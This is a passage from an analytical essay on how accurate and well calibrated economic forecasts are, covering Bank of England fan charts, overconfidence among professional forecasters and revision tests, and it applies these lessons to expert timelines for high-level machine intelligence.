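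Before the pandemic, the Bank's errors were no larger three years ahead than one year ahead, which suggests that its forecasts contained little information beyond the first year. Its large advantage over the simple model shrank within a year and was gone by the second. GDP growth followed a similar pattern. For unemployment, the simple model was more accurate at first, with an error 0.3 times the Bank's for the current quarter and 0.8 times a year ahead. The Bank attributes part of this to the government repeatedly changing the end date of its pandemic job-support scheme, which the forecasts had taken into account.

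*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the Bank's report, also tested a "no change" rule for inflation. Three years ahead, the rule's error was 1.41 times the Bank's, while the autoregressive model's was 1.04 times. The Bank knew that unusual inflation would probably not last three years, but a simple statistical model would also have predicted this.

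Coroneo's outside evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), reached a similar verdict by comparing the Bank's inflation forecasts from 2014 to 2023 with "no change" and an autoregressive model. The Bank's forecasts did better in almost every comparison, but often by too little to rule out chance. For the second half of the period, from 2019, the result depended on how heavily Coroneo penalized large errors. Measured by absolute error, the Bank significantly outperformed "no change" at every horizon and the autoregressive model up to a year ahead, but at two and three years the autoregressive model's average absolute error was slightly smaller. Coroneo also compared the Bank with the roughly 30 forecasters whose predictions the UK Treasury publishes, and found almost no significant difference. That comparison used only 20 year-end forecasts, and both sides may have relied on the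 same financial-market expectations of interest rates.

None of this protected anyone who relied on the forecasts in 2021. In August of that year the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% and then gradually fall to its 2% target. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. Staff later reran the forecast with the energy prices that actually followed, and this accounted for about half of the error. Successive forecasts for that same quarter show how late the useful information arrived:

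| Bank forecast made in | Inflation forecast for the last quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 3.4% |
| February 2022 | 5.8% |
| May 2022 | 10.2% |
| August 2022 | 13.1% |
| November 2022 | 10.9% |

The Bank can miss by this much and still have a good record relative to other forecasters, because a surprise such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine raises everyone's errors together. Comparing the Bank with its rivals removes that shared error, which is sensible for judging the Bank's competence. But someone deciding whether to take out a fixed-rate mortgage is affected by the whole error, so they need to know how wrong the best available forecast is likely to be.

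### Five years and beyond

Many official forecasts extend less than five years ahead. Euro-area central bank staff have published projections up to three years ahead since 2016 (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018, *The trouble with predictions*). At longer range, forecasters can rarely tell whether growth in a particular year will be above or below average, so their forecasts are mostly the average growth rate. The main risk is that their estimate of the average is wrong or that the average has changed.

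The Bank's figures suggest that this danger is already large at three years. Mean squared error can be split into two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

From 2015 to 2019, the Bank's three-year GDP growth forecasts had a typical error of 0.8 points and were on average 0.7 points too high. This average overestimate accounted for about three quarters of the squared error (0.49 of 0.64), and the rest came from missing the ups and downs in growth. For unemployment, the average error accounted for more than 80% of the squared error. These figures rest on only a few overlapping forecasts, so the exact shares mean little, but the Bank also notes that forecasts persistently overestimated productivity trends in the 2010s.

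The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK government's official five-year forecasts, had the same problem. For years it expected productivity growth to recover toward its pace before the 2008 financial crisis, and was repeatedly wrong. In November 2017 it cut its forecast of productivity growth substantially. Such errors accumulate over time. If forecast productivity growth is 2% a year and actual growth is 0.5%, the forecast level of productivity will be 7.7% too high after five years and 16% too high after ten.

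Forecasters sometimes learn that a country's average growth rate has changed. During the 1990s, panels gradually raised their initial growth forecasts for Ireland, which was booming, and lowered those for Japan, which was stagnating. But Isiklar and Lahiri found that even forecasts made one month before the end of the year repeatedly underestimated Irish growth.

Forecasts at much longer range have rarely been tested, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock and co-authors graded political forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose questions about rare changes, namely which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would shift. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy on borders fell faster with distance. Expertise can therefore retain some value over decades on some subjects.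 But high accuracy was easier to achieve on these questions, because when change is rare, predicting no change is right most of the time. Good scores on them are weak evidence that the same people could date a transformation that has never happened before.

### AI timelines of two, ten and thirty years

The two-quarter limit on forecasting GDP growth does not necessarily apply to AI, because GDP growth returns to its average quickly, while many measures of AI ability keep rising. These measures are more like the *level* of GDP. Economists can't say whether growth will be above average in ten years, but they can be fairly confident that output in most countries will be higher than it is now. How far ahead an AI trend is useful depends on how persistent the *pace* of progress is, which has to be measured from technology's own record. The ratio also has no direct equivalent for an AI timeline,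 because the arrival of HLMI is a single event with no long-run average.

Uncertainty about the pace still matters more for distant dates. If the average pace turns out to be anywhere from half to double the current pace, a milestone that is 2 years away at the current pace will arrive in 1 to 4 years, one that is 10 years away in 5 to 20, and one that is 30 years away in 15 to 60. Uncertainty about how much progress a milestone requires widens each range further.

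Forecasters can base a two-year timeline on existing systems and recent trends, and people can soon check whether it was right. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is one example. The fair benchmark is a forecast that the recent trend will continue, and forecasters who beat it several times would earn some trust for predictions about two years ahead.

A ten-year forecast depends much more than a short-term one on whether the trend will speed up or stall. Economists seldom predicted such changes even a year ahead, and they sometimes kept forecasting from a mistaken trend for years. A ten-year AI timeline should therefore cover a wide range of dates, and readers should give little weight to the difference between median forecasts of 2035 and 2038.

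A thirty-year timeline is mostly a judgment about whether HLMI is achievable and whether anything will block it for decades. It may contain almost no information about timing. For example, a forecaster with no idea which years are more likely than others might assume a 4% chance that HLMI arrives in any given year if it hasn't already. The probability of arrival would then be 8% within two years, 34% within ten and 71% within thirty.

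## Whether stated uncertainty can be believed: fan charts and probability ranges

Forecasters can warn users about fading accuracy by giving a range with each forecast. The warning helps only if the range is about as wide as the errors that follow. Economists have published ranges and density forecasts long enough for researchers to check this. The two best-studied records are the Bank of England's fan charts and the probabilities given by panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF).

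### How the Bank of England made a fan chart

The Bank published its first fan chart in February 1996. For the three years before that, it had drawn a shaded area extending above and below its central forecast by the average absolute error of the previous ten years. According to *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), readers often mistook the edges of this area for upper and lower limits, although the Bank expected inflation to land between them only a little over half the time. This is consistent with a normal distribution, in which 58% of outcomes lie within the average absolute error, or 0.80 standard deviations, of the center.

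The fan chart replaced the single shaded area with a full probability distribution for each future quarter. The Bank's interest-rate committee and staff built it in three stages, beginning with the central path. The committee chose the economic assumptions it thought most likely, and the staff used models to turn them into a path for inflation. This path was the *mode* of the distribution, its most likely value. The early charts assumed that interest rates would not change, and the bands did not include uncertainty about rates.

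The next step was to set the spread. The staff started from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and the committee then decided whether the future looked more uncertain than those errors suggested, or less. In February 2003, for example, it temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war in Iraq.

The last stage was the skew, which reflected risks that were larger on one side. In 1997 several building societies (lenders owned by their members) became banks, and their members received windfalls. The Bank's central view was that households would spend only a small part of this money in the first year, but it thought spending was more likely to be above that amount than below it. For each such risk, the staff simulated the alternative's effect on inflation and multiplied that effect by the probability the committee gave the alternative. A 20% chance of extra spending that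 adds 1 percentage point to inflation would contribute 0.2 points. The sum of these contributions set the gap between the mean and the mode.

A *two-piece normal distribution* combines the mode, spread and skew. It consists of half of one bell curve and half of another, joined at the mode:

f(x) = 2 ÷ [√(2π) × (σ₁ + σ₂)] × exp[−(x − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)]

Here μ is the mode, and σ equals σ₁ for values below the mode and σ₂ for values above it. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, the curve is an ordinary normal distribution. Britton and colleagues wrote the same curve with one spread, s, and a skew parameter γ between −1 and 1, so that σ₁ = s ÷ √(1 − γ) and σ₂ = s ÷ √(1 + γ). Two useful results follow:

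mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

probability of an outcome above the mode = σ₂ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂)

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2.5%, σ₁ is 1 point and σ₂ is 1.5 points. The mean is then 2.9%, and inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding the "central" forecast.

The staff drew the chart by shading a dark central band holding 10% of the probability, then adding pairs of lighter bands, each pair holding another 10%, until the colored area held 90%. One outcome in ten should therefore fall outside the colored area.

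Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, pointed out that using the mode as the central path understates average inflation when the larger risks are on the upside. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Ramsden describing a "historically large skew" in the inflation fan at a press conference in November 2022. Anyone who looked only at the darkest band that month would have seen a lower inflation forecast than the Bank's own average.

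### Testing a distribution against outcomes

One inflation figure can't show whether a distribution was right, but a series of them can. The standard method is the *probability integral transform*, which converts each outcome into its percentile in the distribution that the forecaster gave beforehand:

z = F(outcome)

F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, so F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x. Suppose the inflation forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and inflation turns out to be 3%. About 84% of the distribution lies below 3%, so z is 0.84.

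If the forecasts are right, an outcome has a 10% chance of landing below the 10th percentile, a 10% chance of landing between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. Over many forecasts, the values of z should therefore be uniform (spread evenly between 0 and 1). Values bunched around 0.5 mean that the distributions were too wide, and values piled up near 0 and 1 mean that they were too narrow. If most values are above 0.5, the forecasts were too low.

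Overlapping forecasts make calibration harder to test. Two-year forecasts made in February and May share seven of their eight quarters, so a single surprise can push both outcomes toward the same end of their forecast distributions. Twenty such forecasts provide much less evidence than 20 separate ones, and a test that ignores the overlap will too often find faults in well-calibrated forecasts. Even a forecaster who published the same long-run distribution every quarter could pass, because the test measures calibration, not resolution (how well forecasts distinguish between periods with different outcomes).

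### Two decades of tests

Kenneth Wallis, a British econometrician, carried out the first evaluations. The 2001 version of Wallis's *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* compared how many inflation outcomes fell in each part of the distribution with how many the forecasts implied. The forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but those for one year ahead were less so. The 2002 version concluded that the fans widened too quickly and that the Bank had worried too much about inflation turning out high. The second finding concerns the skew, the part of the chart that most depended on the committee's judgment. Wallis's *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (2004), which used data to the end of 2003, found that the central forecasts were unbiased but the distributions substantially overstated the uncertainty.

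The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) reported similar figures. It lists Michael Clements among the outside researchers who pointed out in 2004 that outcomes were falling too close to the center of the charts.

| | Outcomes | In the central 30% of the fan | In the central 50% of the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, 2 years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
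| Growth, 1 year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| Growth, 2 years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

The 82% is weaker evidence against the fans than it would be if the 22 outcomes were independent. The forecasts date from February 1998 to May 2003 and each is for two years ahead, so only about three of them don't overlap. With independent outcomes, a correct fan would have had 18 or more of the 22 in its central half only about once in 450 tries. The Bank also ran a formal test that partly allows for the overlap, and the inflation fans still failed it at the longest horizons.

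Growth fans, by contrast, were too narrow at short horizons. Many outcomes landed above the 90th percentile of forecasts made only a few months earlier, mainly because the statistical office later revised its growth figures upward. The Bank widened the fans at those horizons in August 2005 in response.

The inflation fans were too wide because the Bank based them on ten years of past errors, and the economy had since become calmer. As the turbulent years dropped out of the window, the Bank nearly halved the width of the inflation fan between 1998 and 2005. Its economists denied that it should have narrowed the fan faster. They could not yet explain the calm, so they did not know whether it would last, and a risk that fails to materialize may still have been real. Later events strengthen that defense, because a forecaster who had narrowed the fans to fit the quiet years would have been even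 less prepared for the financial crisis and the inflation of 2022.

Researchers can also grade a fan chart on yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation will exceed the target, because the area above the target gives the probability. Galbraith and van Norden did this in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* (2009), using the inflation target and 2.5% growth as thresholds. Earlier tests had covered only calibration, but theirs also measured resolution. Their results reinforced the earlier evidence of the charts' limitations.

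The most recent evaluation, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025), covers a much longer record, with forecasts from 2004 to early 2025. Three of its seven authors work at the Bank. It uses several tests that allow for overlap. One of them assesses all horizons together and has three versions, which differ in the horizons they weight most heavily. The inflation fans passed all three versions, and the growth fans failed two.

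The Bank's forecasts passed this test even though inflation in 2022 rose 8.2 points above its August 2021 forecast. The test covers the whole spread of percentiles over two decades, and one long run of extreme outcomes counts as little more than one event. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated over 20 years and still give very little warning of the worst episode.

Aikman and colleagues also compared the fans with distributions from *quantile regression*, a statistical method that uses current conditions, such as credit growth and oil prices, to estimate each percentile of the outcome separately. For inflation, the fans were more accurate at nearly every horizon. For growth a year or more ahead, the statistical method was better at the extremes, but its growth distributions failed all three versions of the calibration test. So we can't conclude from the growth fans' faults that a better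 method was readily available.

### Bernanke's case against the charts

By the time of that evaluation, Bernanke (2024) had already advised the Bank to abandon the charts. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, he argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not communicate more directly, and received little attention from the public.

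The complaint about foundations is that the Bank set the fan's width and skew by mixing past errors with the committee's judgment, so a reader could not tell how much of a wide band came from large past errors and how much from current worries. Bernanke also noted that the Bank's central forecast used the interest rates that markets expected, even when the committee disagreed with them. The fan therefore describes the uncertainty around a path that the committee may not believe.

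Defenders of the charts can point to the purposes Britton and colleagues gave in 1998. The charts were meant to draw attention away from small changes in the central forecast. Making them also forced the committee to consider where its view was most likely to be wrong, and left a record of every judgment so the Bank could later check which risks it had estimated correctly. Aikman and colleagues accept that the charts blurred past errors and judgment together, but argue that policymakers still need numerical estimates of risk and ways to grade them.

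The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. Bernanke's second and third reasons concern what readers got from the charts, and good calibration doesn't answer them. But calibration matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the forecaster. Researchers could discover that the inflation fans were too wide in 2003 only because the Bank had published probabilities. Scenarios, which Bernanke wanted the Bank to use more, can't be graded this way unless someone attaches probabilities to them.

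### Individual economists are too sure of themselves

Committees produce fan charts knowing that outsiders will check the bands, while SPF panelists fill in their probability bins alone and anonymously. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined 16,559 of the panelists' forecasts made since 1968. Panelists were 53% confident on average and were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024).

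A panelist counts as "right" here only if the outcome landed in the bin to which they had given the most probability. A panelist who favors 2% to 3% is wrong if growth is 3.1%, so a success rate of 23% is compatible with quite small errors. But panelists knew how wide the bins were when they chose their probabilities, so the gap between their stated confidence and their success rate still shows overconfidence. Even when they put 100% on a single bin, they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

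The errors showed little sign of optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). The researchers explored one half of the data and gave priority to results that also appeared in the other half, which makes their findings less likely to be chance patterns. More experienced panelists were right more often, but they were also more confident, so experience did not eliminate overconfidence.

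Panelists tended to be overconfident in forecasts more than a year ahead and underconfident in nearer ones, a difference that is lost when all horizons are averaged together. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, compared panelists' squared errors from 1982 to 2022 with the variance of the distributions they had given. If the distributions were the right width, the ratio would be about 1. For forecasts between one and two years ahead it was between 2 and 4, so the distributions should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide (the square root of the ratio). For forecasts less than a year ahead the ratio was below 1, so panelists were more accurate than they realized. The evidence of overconfidence at longer horizons is stronger for growth than for inflation, where the margin of error always included 1.

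Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, found much the same pattern in forecasts of annual growth and inflation for 1983 to 2010. In the last quarter of a year, the panel's average growth forecast for that year was usually within about half a point of the outcome, but the panelists' probability distributions implied a margin of about a full point. For inflation forecasts made that late in the year, their stated uncertainty was about two and a half times too large.

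The carryover in annual growth figures shows how excessive this caution was. Annual growth is roughly a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates. From the second quarter of the previous year to the last quarter of the target year, the weights are

¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½, ¼

By the final quarter only the last term is unknown. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the remaining standard deviation is

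√(¼² ÷ sum of all seven squared weights) = √(0.0625 ÷ 2.75) = 0.15

of what it was before any of the seven quarters had begun. Uncertainty should therefore shrink by 85%. Panelists did reduce their stated uncertainty as the year went on, but by much less than that.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Berkeley study, which found a huge gap between confidence and success at short horizons too. The studies graded different things and cover different years. Clements left out the surveys before mid-1981 because panelists were then forecasting growth without adjusting for inflation, and some of the inflation questions referred to other years. The results that separate the horizons are more useful for deciding how much to widen a forecast.

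Panelists also differ greatly in how much uncertainty they report. In their distributions for growth in the following year, the standard deviation was usually below 1 point for the most confident panelists and often above 2 for the least confident. And they didn't always notice when forecasting became harder. Their average uncertainty about growth doubled when the pandemic struck in 2020, but their uncertainty about inflation rose only modestly from 2020 to 2022, even as most of them sharply raised their inflation forecasts.

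### Why disagreement is a poor substitute

Many surveys collect only point forecasts, so analysts often use the spread among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty. The two are different quantities. If every panelist's distribution gets equal weight in an average distribution, then

variance of the average distribution = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Disagreement is only the last term. Suppose ten economists all forecast growth of 2%, and each thinks the outcome could easily be 1.5 points higher or lower. Their disagreement is zero, but all ten are very uncertain. Economists who use the same data and similar models can easily end up in this position, and so can forecasters who read one another's work.

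Disagreement can still be a sign that stated ranges are too narrow. *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision* (Little, Moore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty within a model from uncertainty about which model is right. In its experiment, participants looked at a scatterplot and predicted values outside it. They widened their stated uncertainty more when the points were noisy than when several curves could have fitted them. When more than one curve was plausible, participants disagreed more and were more overprecise.

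The same study found that SPF panelists overstated their precision more on problems where they disagreed more. Each seems to have allowed for ordinary noise but not for the possibility that a colleague's approach was correct. So experts' individual ranges deserve less trust when their forecasts are far apart, though agreement is little evidence of how large their shared error could be.

### Ranges built from past errors

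A forecaster can base an uncertainty range on the size of past forecast errors rather than on anyone's sense of confidence. The Federal Reserve does this for its policymakers' projections. It takes the root mean squared error of private and government forecasts at the same horizon over the previous 20 years, and adds it to and subtracts it from the central projection. If errors are roughly normal and the future resembles those 20 years, about 70% of outcomes should fall within the range.

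The second condition is the weak point. A range based on the Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation errors in 2015–19 would have been 1.2 percentage points wide, but the errors of 2022–25 required a range of 7.4 points. Using errors from a longer period reduces this risk because it includes more kinds of shocks, but it also makes ranges too wide in calm periods, as the early fan charts were.

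### The widening factor

When forecasters have a record of stated ranges, past errors can be used to correct the ranges themselves. Suppose someone's 80% ranges have held only 50% of outcomes, and both the forecasts and the errors follow normal distributions with the same center. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side, measured with the forecaster's stated standard deviation. A range that holds 50% extends only 0.67 standard deviations, measured with the true one. Both describe the same range, so

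1.28 × stated standard deviation = 0.67 × true standard deviation

true ÷ stated = 1.28 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.9

A forecaster whose 80% ranges have contained the outcome about half the time should make every range about 1.9 times as wide. An 80% range for inflation of 1% to 3% becomes 0.1% to 3.9%. For any other record, the factor is the distance either side of the mean that covers the stated share of a normal distribution, divided by the distance that covers the actual share.

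Several groups have records that allow the same calculation. Moore, in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, described a study in which finance chiefs of US companies gave 80% ranges for stock market returns. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, reviewed experiments in which people answered questions such as how long the Nile is. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* tested experts' predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic.

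| | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on COVID-19 | 75% | under 50% | over 1.7 |
| People answering factual questions | 90% | under 50% | over 2.4 |
| Finance chiefs on stock returns | 80% | under 33% | about 3 or more |

The SPF panelists who were 53% confident and right 23% of the time would need to widen their distributions by a factor of about 2.5, if their favored bins were in the middle of those distributions. This figure is rough, but it is in the same range.

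The factor corrects only the width of a range. In the COVID-19 study, deaths and infections were substantially higher than most experts had predicted, so much of the problem was that the ranges were centered too low. Widening such a range on both sides eventually captures the outcome, but it also adds low values that deserved less probability. If a forecaster's errors mostly go one way, the first step should be to move the center.

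Estimating the factor well also takes a long record. If 5 of 10 independent outcomes have landed inside someone's 80% ranges, the best estimate is 1.9, but the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 (no correction) to more than 5. If 50 of 100 have landed inside, the factor is plausibly between about 1.5 and 2.5. Forecasts that overlap or share the same surprises provide less evidence than these counts suggest.

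Economists can make this kind of correction to a complete distribution as well as to a single range. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, Han and Budescu designed a method that adjusts entire distributions with one parameter and illustrated its benefits on the European Central Bank's panel. Using one parameter is sensible when the record is short, because a more flexible correction would partly fit chance errors. But the SPF results suggest that a single factor should not cover all horizons. A factor of 1.9 might suit forecasts two years ahead but would worsen those for the current quarter, which are already too wide.

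### Ranges for AI that cannot all be right

Forecasters of AI don't yet have long records from which to estimate such a factor. But we can sometimes tell that their ranges are too narrow before any outcome is known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini announced a public forecasting exercise in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Carlini had noticed that many people were very confident about AI's future, and thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier. Participants gave 90% ranges for future AI progress, and many of these ranges were so narrow that a good number had to be wrong.

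We can sometimes tell that a group's ranges are poorly calibrated before we know the outcome, because two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain the answer. The share of ranges that turn out right can't exceed the largest share that include any one value. Suppose 100 people each give a 90% range for a benchmark score, and 55 of the ranges lie entirely below 60% while the other 45 lie entirely above it. At least 45 people will be wrong whatever the score is, but only about 10 should be if the group is well calibrated.

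On a single question this could be bad luck, since well-calibrated people sometimes miss together. If it happens on question after question, the group is overprecise. Its average coverage can't be higher than the average of those largest shares, so the same formula gives a minimum widening factor before the outcomes are known. In this example coverage is at most 55%, and the factor is at least 1.64 ÷ 0.76, or about 2.2. The test can't rule out overprecision, however, because if everyone's range is narrow and in the same place, the ranges overlap perfectly and may still all be wrong.

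Anyone can check whether experts' AI timelines conflict, provided that the experts give ranges as well as medians. If one expert's 90% range for high-level machine intelligence is 2027 to 2033 and another's is 2040 to 2090, and both mean the same thing by the term, at least one range will be wrong. A reader who can't tell which expert has the better model should hold a wider range than either.

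## How forecasts are revised and what forecasters gain by them

Revisions, like conflicting ranges, can expose a problem with forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Most forecasters publish a new forecast of the same event every month or quarter, and the pattern of changes gives some indication of whether they absorb new information as it arrives.

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of this. It applies to successive forecasts of one fixed event, such as economic growth in 2027. If the forecaster makes full use of the information available each time, then

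expected next revision, given all past revisions = 0

Someone who can tell in March that they will raise their forecast in June already has a reason to raise it in March. Suppose new data justify cutting a growth forecast from 3% to 1%, but an economist moves only half the remaining distance each quarter. The forecasts will be 3%, 2%, 1.5% and 1.25%, and anyone who saw the first cut could have predicted the others. Nordhaus found this kind of pattern in real forecasts, where revisions tended to be in the same direction as the ones before them. Economists' small, repeated cuts before recessions look similar.

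A single run of revisions is weak evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly. The Bank of England's forecasts of inflation for the end of 2022 rose by 2.4, 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points in successive quarters before falling by 2.2. The three increases could reflect slow updating, but Russia invaded Ukraine between the first and second, and an efficient forecaster would also have had to raise its forecast again. The test needs many events, so that surprises in one direction can offset surprises in the other.

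### When revisions predict errors

Once outcomes are known, researchers can also check whether each revision was the right size. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) did this with a simple regression:

error = α + β × revision

The error is the outcome minus the new forecast, and the revision is the new forecast minus the previous one. The constant α measures any steady tendency to forecast too low or too high. Suppose α is zero and a panel raises its inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If β is 0.5, inflation after such a revision averages 3.5%, so the panel *underreacted* and should have raised its forecast by 1.5 points. If β is −0.2, inflation averages 2.8%, so the panel *overreacted* and should have raised its forecast by only 0.8 points. In general, the right revision is (1 + β) times the one the forecaster made.

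Broer and Kohlhas ran the regression in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* on forecasts about a year ahead, once for the panel's average forecast and once for individual panelists. The US figures below use the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) from 1970 to early 2020, and the last row uses the European Central Bank's similar panel. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | β for the average forecast | β for individual forecasts |
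|---|---|---|
| US inflation (GDP prices) | 1.12 (0.29) | −0.20 (0.07) |
| US inflation (consumer prices) | 0.28 (0.23) | −0.29 (0.10) |
| US GDP growth | 0.78 (0.26) | −0.19 (0.06) |
| Euro-area GDP growth | 0.62 (0.23) | 0.41 (0.17) |

According to the first row, when the average inflation forecast rose by 0.5 points, it should have risen by about 1.1. But when a single panelist raised a forecast by 0.5 points, a rise of 0.4 would have been more accurate. So the panel as a whole underreacted while its members overreacted. The euro-area survey is an exception, although Broer and Kohlhas's data from it start only in 2000 and the estimates are less certain.

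The same conflict appears across many other measures. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, examined 14 SPF variables, including housing starts and interest rates. Average forecasts underreacted for almost all of them. As Pedro Bordalo and co-authors had found in 2020, individual forecasts often overreacted, with clear exceptions for unemployment and the three-month interest rate. However, the individual pattern has limited practical use. In Broer and Kohlhas's inflation data, the size of a panelist's revision explains only about 2% of the variation in errors, compared with 18.5% for the panel average.

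### How a panel can underreact while its members overreact

Both results can hold at once because panelists have different information. Suppose they all start with the same forecast, m. Each then receives a private signal, such as a client's pricing plans or the output of an in-house model, which equals the true outcome plus some noise. Because the signal is noisy, a sensible forecaster moves only a fraction G of the way toward it:

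new forecast = m + G × (signal − m)

The best fraction, K, depends on how uncertain the outcome was beforehand and how noisy the signal is:

K = variance of the outcome around m ÷ (that variance + variance of the noise)

In a large panel the noise cancels out, so the average signal is almost exactly right. The average forecast should therefore move all the way to it, but it moves only the fraction G. Working through the regression gives

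β for the average forecast = 1/G − 1

β for an individual forecast = K/G − 1

If every panelist is rational, G equals K, the individual β is zero, and the average β is positive. A consensus can therefore underreact without any panelist making a mistake, because no panelist sees the average signal. If panelists overestimate the precision of their signals, G is larger than K and the individual β is negative, but the average β stays positive as long as G is below 1. The SPF's results for GDP-price inflation fit this simple model if panelists moved 47% of the way toward their own signals when 38% would have been best.

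Real panelists also receive public information, and Adam and colleagues separated out its effect. The SPF questionnaire prints the latest official figures beside the spaces for the new forecasts, so panelists can hardly avoid seeing them. The researchers compared those figures with each panelist's answers from the previous round to measure how much the figures surprised that panelist. They then divided every revision into a response to the official figures, a response to the panelist's earlier forecast, and a remainder that presumably reflects private information.

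Panelists stuck too closely to their earlier forecasts for every variable at every horizon. They underreacted to official figures in most cases and overreacted to their private information in the vast majority. Adam and colleagues estimated that panelists underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of 2 to 5. As this would imply, they also found that errors would have fallen if panelists had responded to the panel's average private signal instead of their own.

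Overconfidence can make forecasters underreact to some public information and overreact to other public information. Broer and Kohlhas found that SPF panelists underreact to changes in unemployment and the exchange rate but overreact to the previous round's consensus forecast. They attribute this to panelists underrating what their colleagues know. A forecaster who does this gives the consensus too little weight, but also expects it to respond weakly to events, and so takes any large movement in it as a sign that something even larger has happened. The forecaster can therefore underreact or overreact to the consensus, depending on which effect is stronger.

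### What forecasters gain from being wrong in a particular direction

So far, this account assumes that forecasters publish what they believe. Those who publish under their own names may have reasons not to, since a forecast can also win clients, promotion or press coverage. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen (2006) analyzed two ways this could distort forecasts. If clients use forecasts to judge how well informed a forecaster is, the forecaster may move an unusual forecast toward what everyone already expected, a form of *herding*. If only the most accurate forecaster is rewarded, forecasters gain by exaggerating any difference from the crowd.

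An example shows how exaggerating can win a forecaster more publicity. Ten economists all believe that next year's growth has a 70% chance of being 2.5%, a 15% chance of being 1% and a 15% chance of being 4%. If all ten forecast 2.5%, they tie for most accurate, and each can expect a tenth of the publicity. If one of them forecasts 1% instead, that economist has a 15% chance of getting all of it. This raises the economist's expected share by half but more than triples their average error, from 0.45 to 1.5 percentage points.

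David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) studied the Blue Chip panel of US business economists, whose forecasts appear under their employers' names. They found that the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. Owen Lamont (2002) found that forecasters made more extreme and less accurate predictions as they became older and better established, which makes sense if a secure reputation makes it less risky to depart from the consensus. Neither result proves that anyone deliberately misreported their beliefs, because people who seek publicity may sincerely hold unusual views.

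Governments have a different motive, because a forecast of strong growth makes a planned budget look affordable. Jeffrey Frankel (2011) studied official forecasts in 33 countries and found them too optimistic on average about both growth and budget balances, especially in booms and at a three-year horizon. The bias was worse in euro-area countries, where governments had to keep deficits under a limit and could meet it on paper by forecasting more growth. Chile, which had given independent experts control over key budget assumptions, did not have this bias. This is unusually good evidence that incentives affect forecasts, because the errors favored the governments making the forecasts and were absent where those governments had less control.

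Incentives explain the SPF's results less well. Its panelists are anonymous, and those at financial firms overreacted about as much as those elsewhere, with a β of −0.38 for both groups. Broer and Kohlhas also showed that the leading models of strategic forecasting predict either that forecasters use public information correctly or that they overreact to all of it, but SPF panelists do neither. Anonymity may not remove every incentive, though, since panelists can submit the same forecasts they sell to clients.

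### How AI researchers' dates have moved

These tests can be adapted to AI timelines, although the record is short. AI Impacts has asked researchers the same question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in several rounds. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the survey paper's own comparison of the first three:

| Survey round | Date by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years away |
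|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely changed over six years, then became 13 years earlier in about a year. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for a related question, when it will be feasible to fully automate every occupation, shifted even more between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116. In October 2025 AI Impacts still listed the results of the 2024 round as forthcoming.

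Some of the change could come from the survey itself. AI Impacts had only 738 respondents in 2022, all of whom had published at one of two conferences, and it drew on a much wider pool in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly identical questions, which makes the rounds easier to compare, but mostly different people answered them. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in another way can shift the median by 10 to 15 years, which is as large as the change between the two rounds. That can't explain a change between rounds that used the same wording, but it suggests that many respondents don't have a firm date in mind. Adamczewski found that the method of combining respondents' answers also strongly affects the result.

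### Why a rational date drifts later

Nordhaus's test needs an adjustment before anyone applies it to a date. As long as an event hasn't happened, the passing of time is itself evidence that it will come later. The median date m is the one for which

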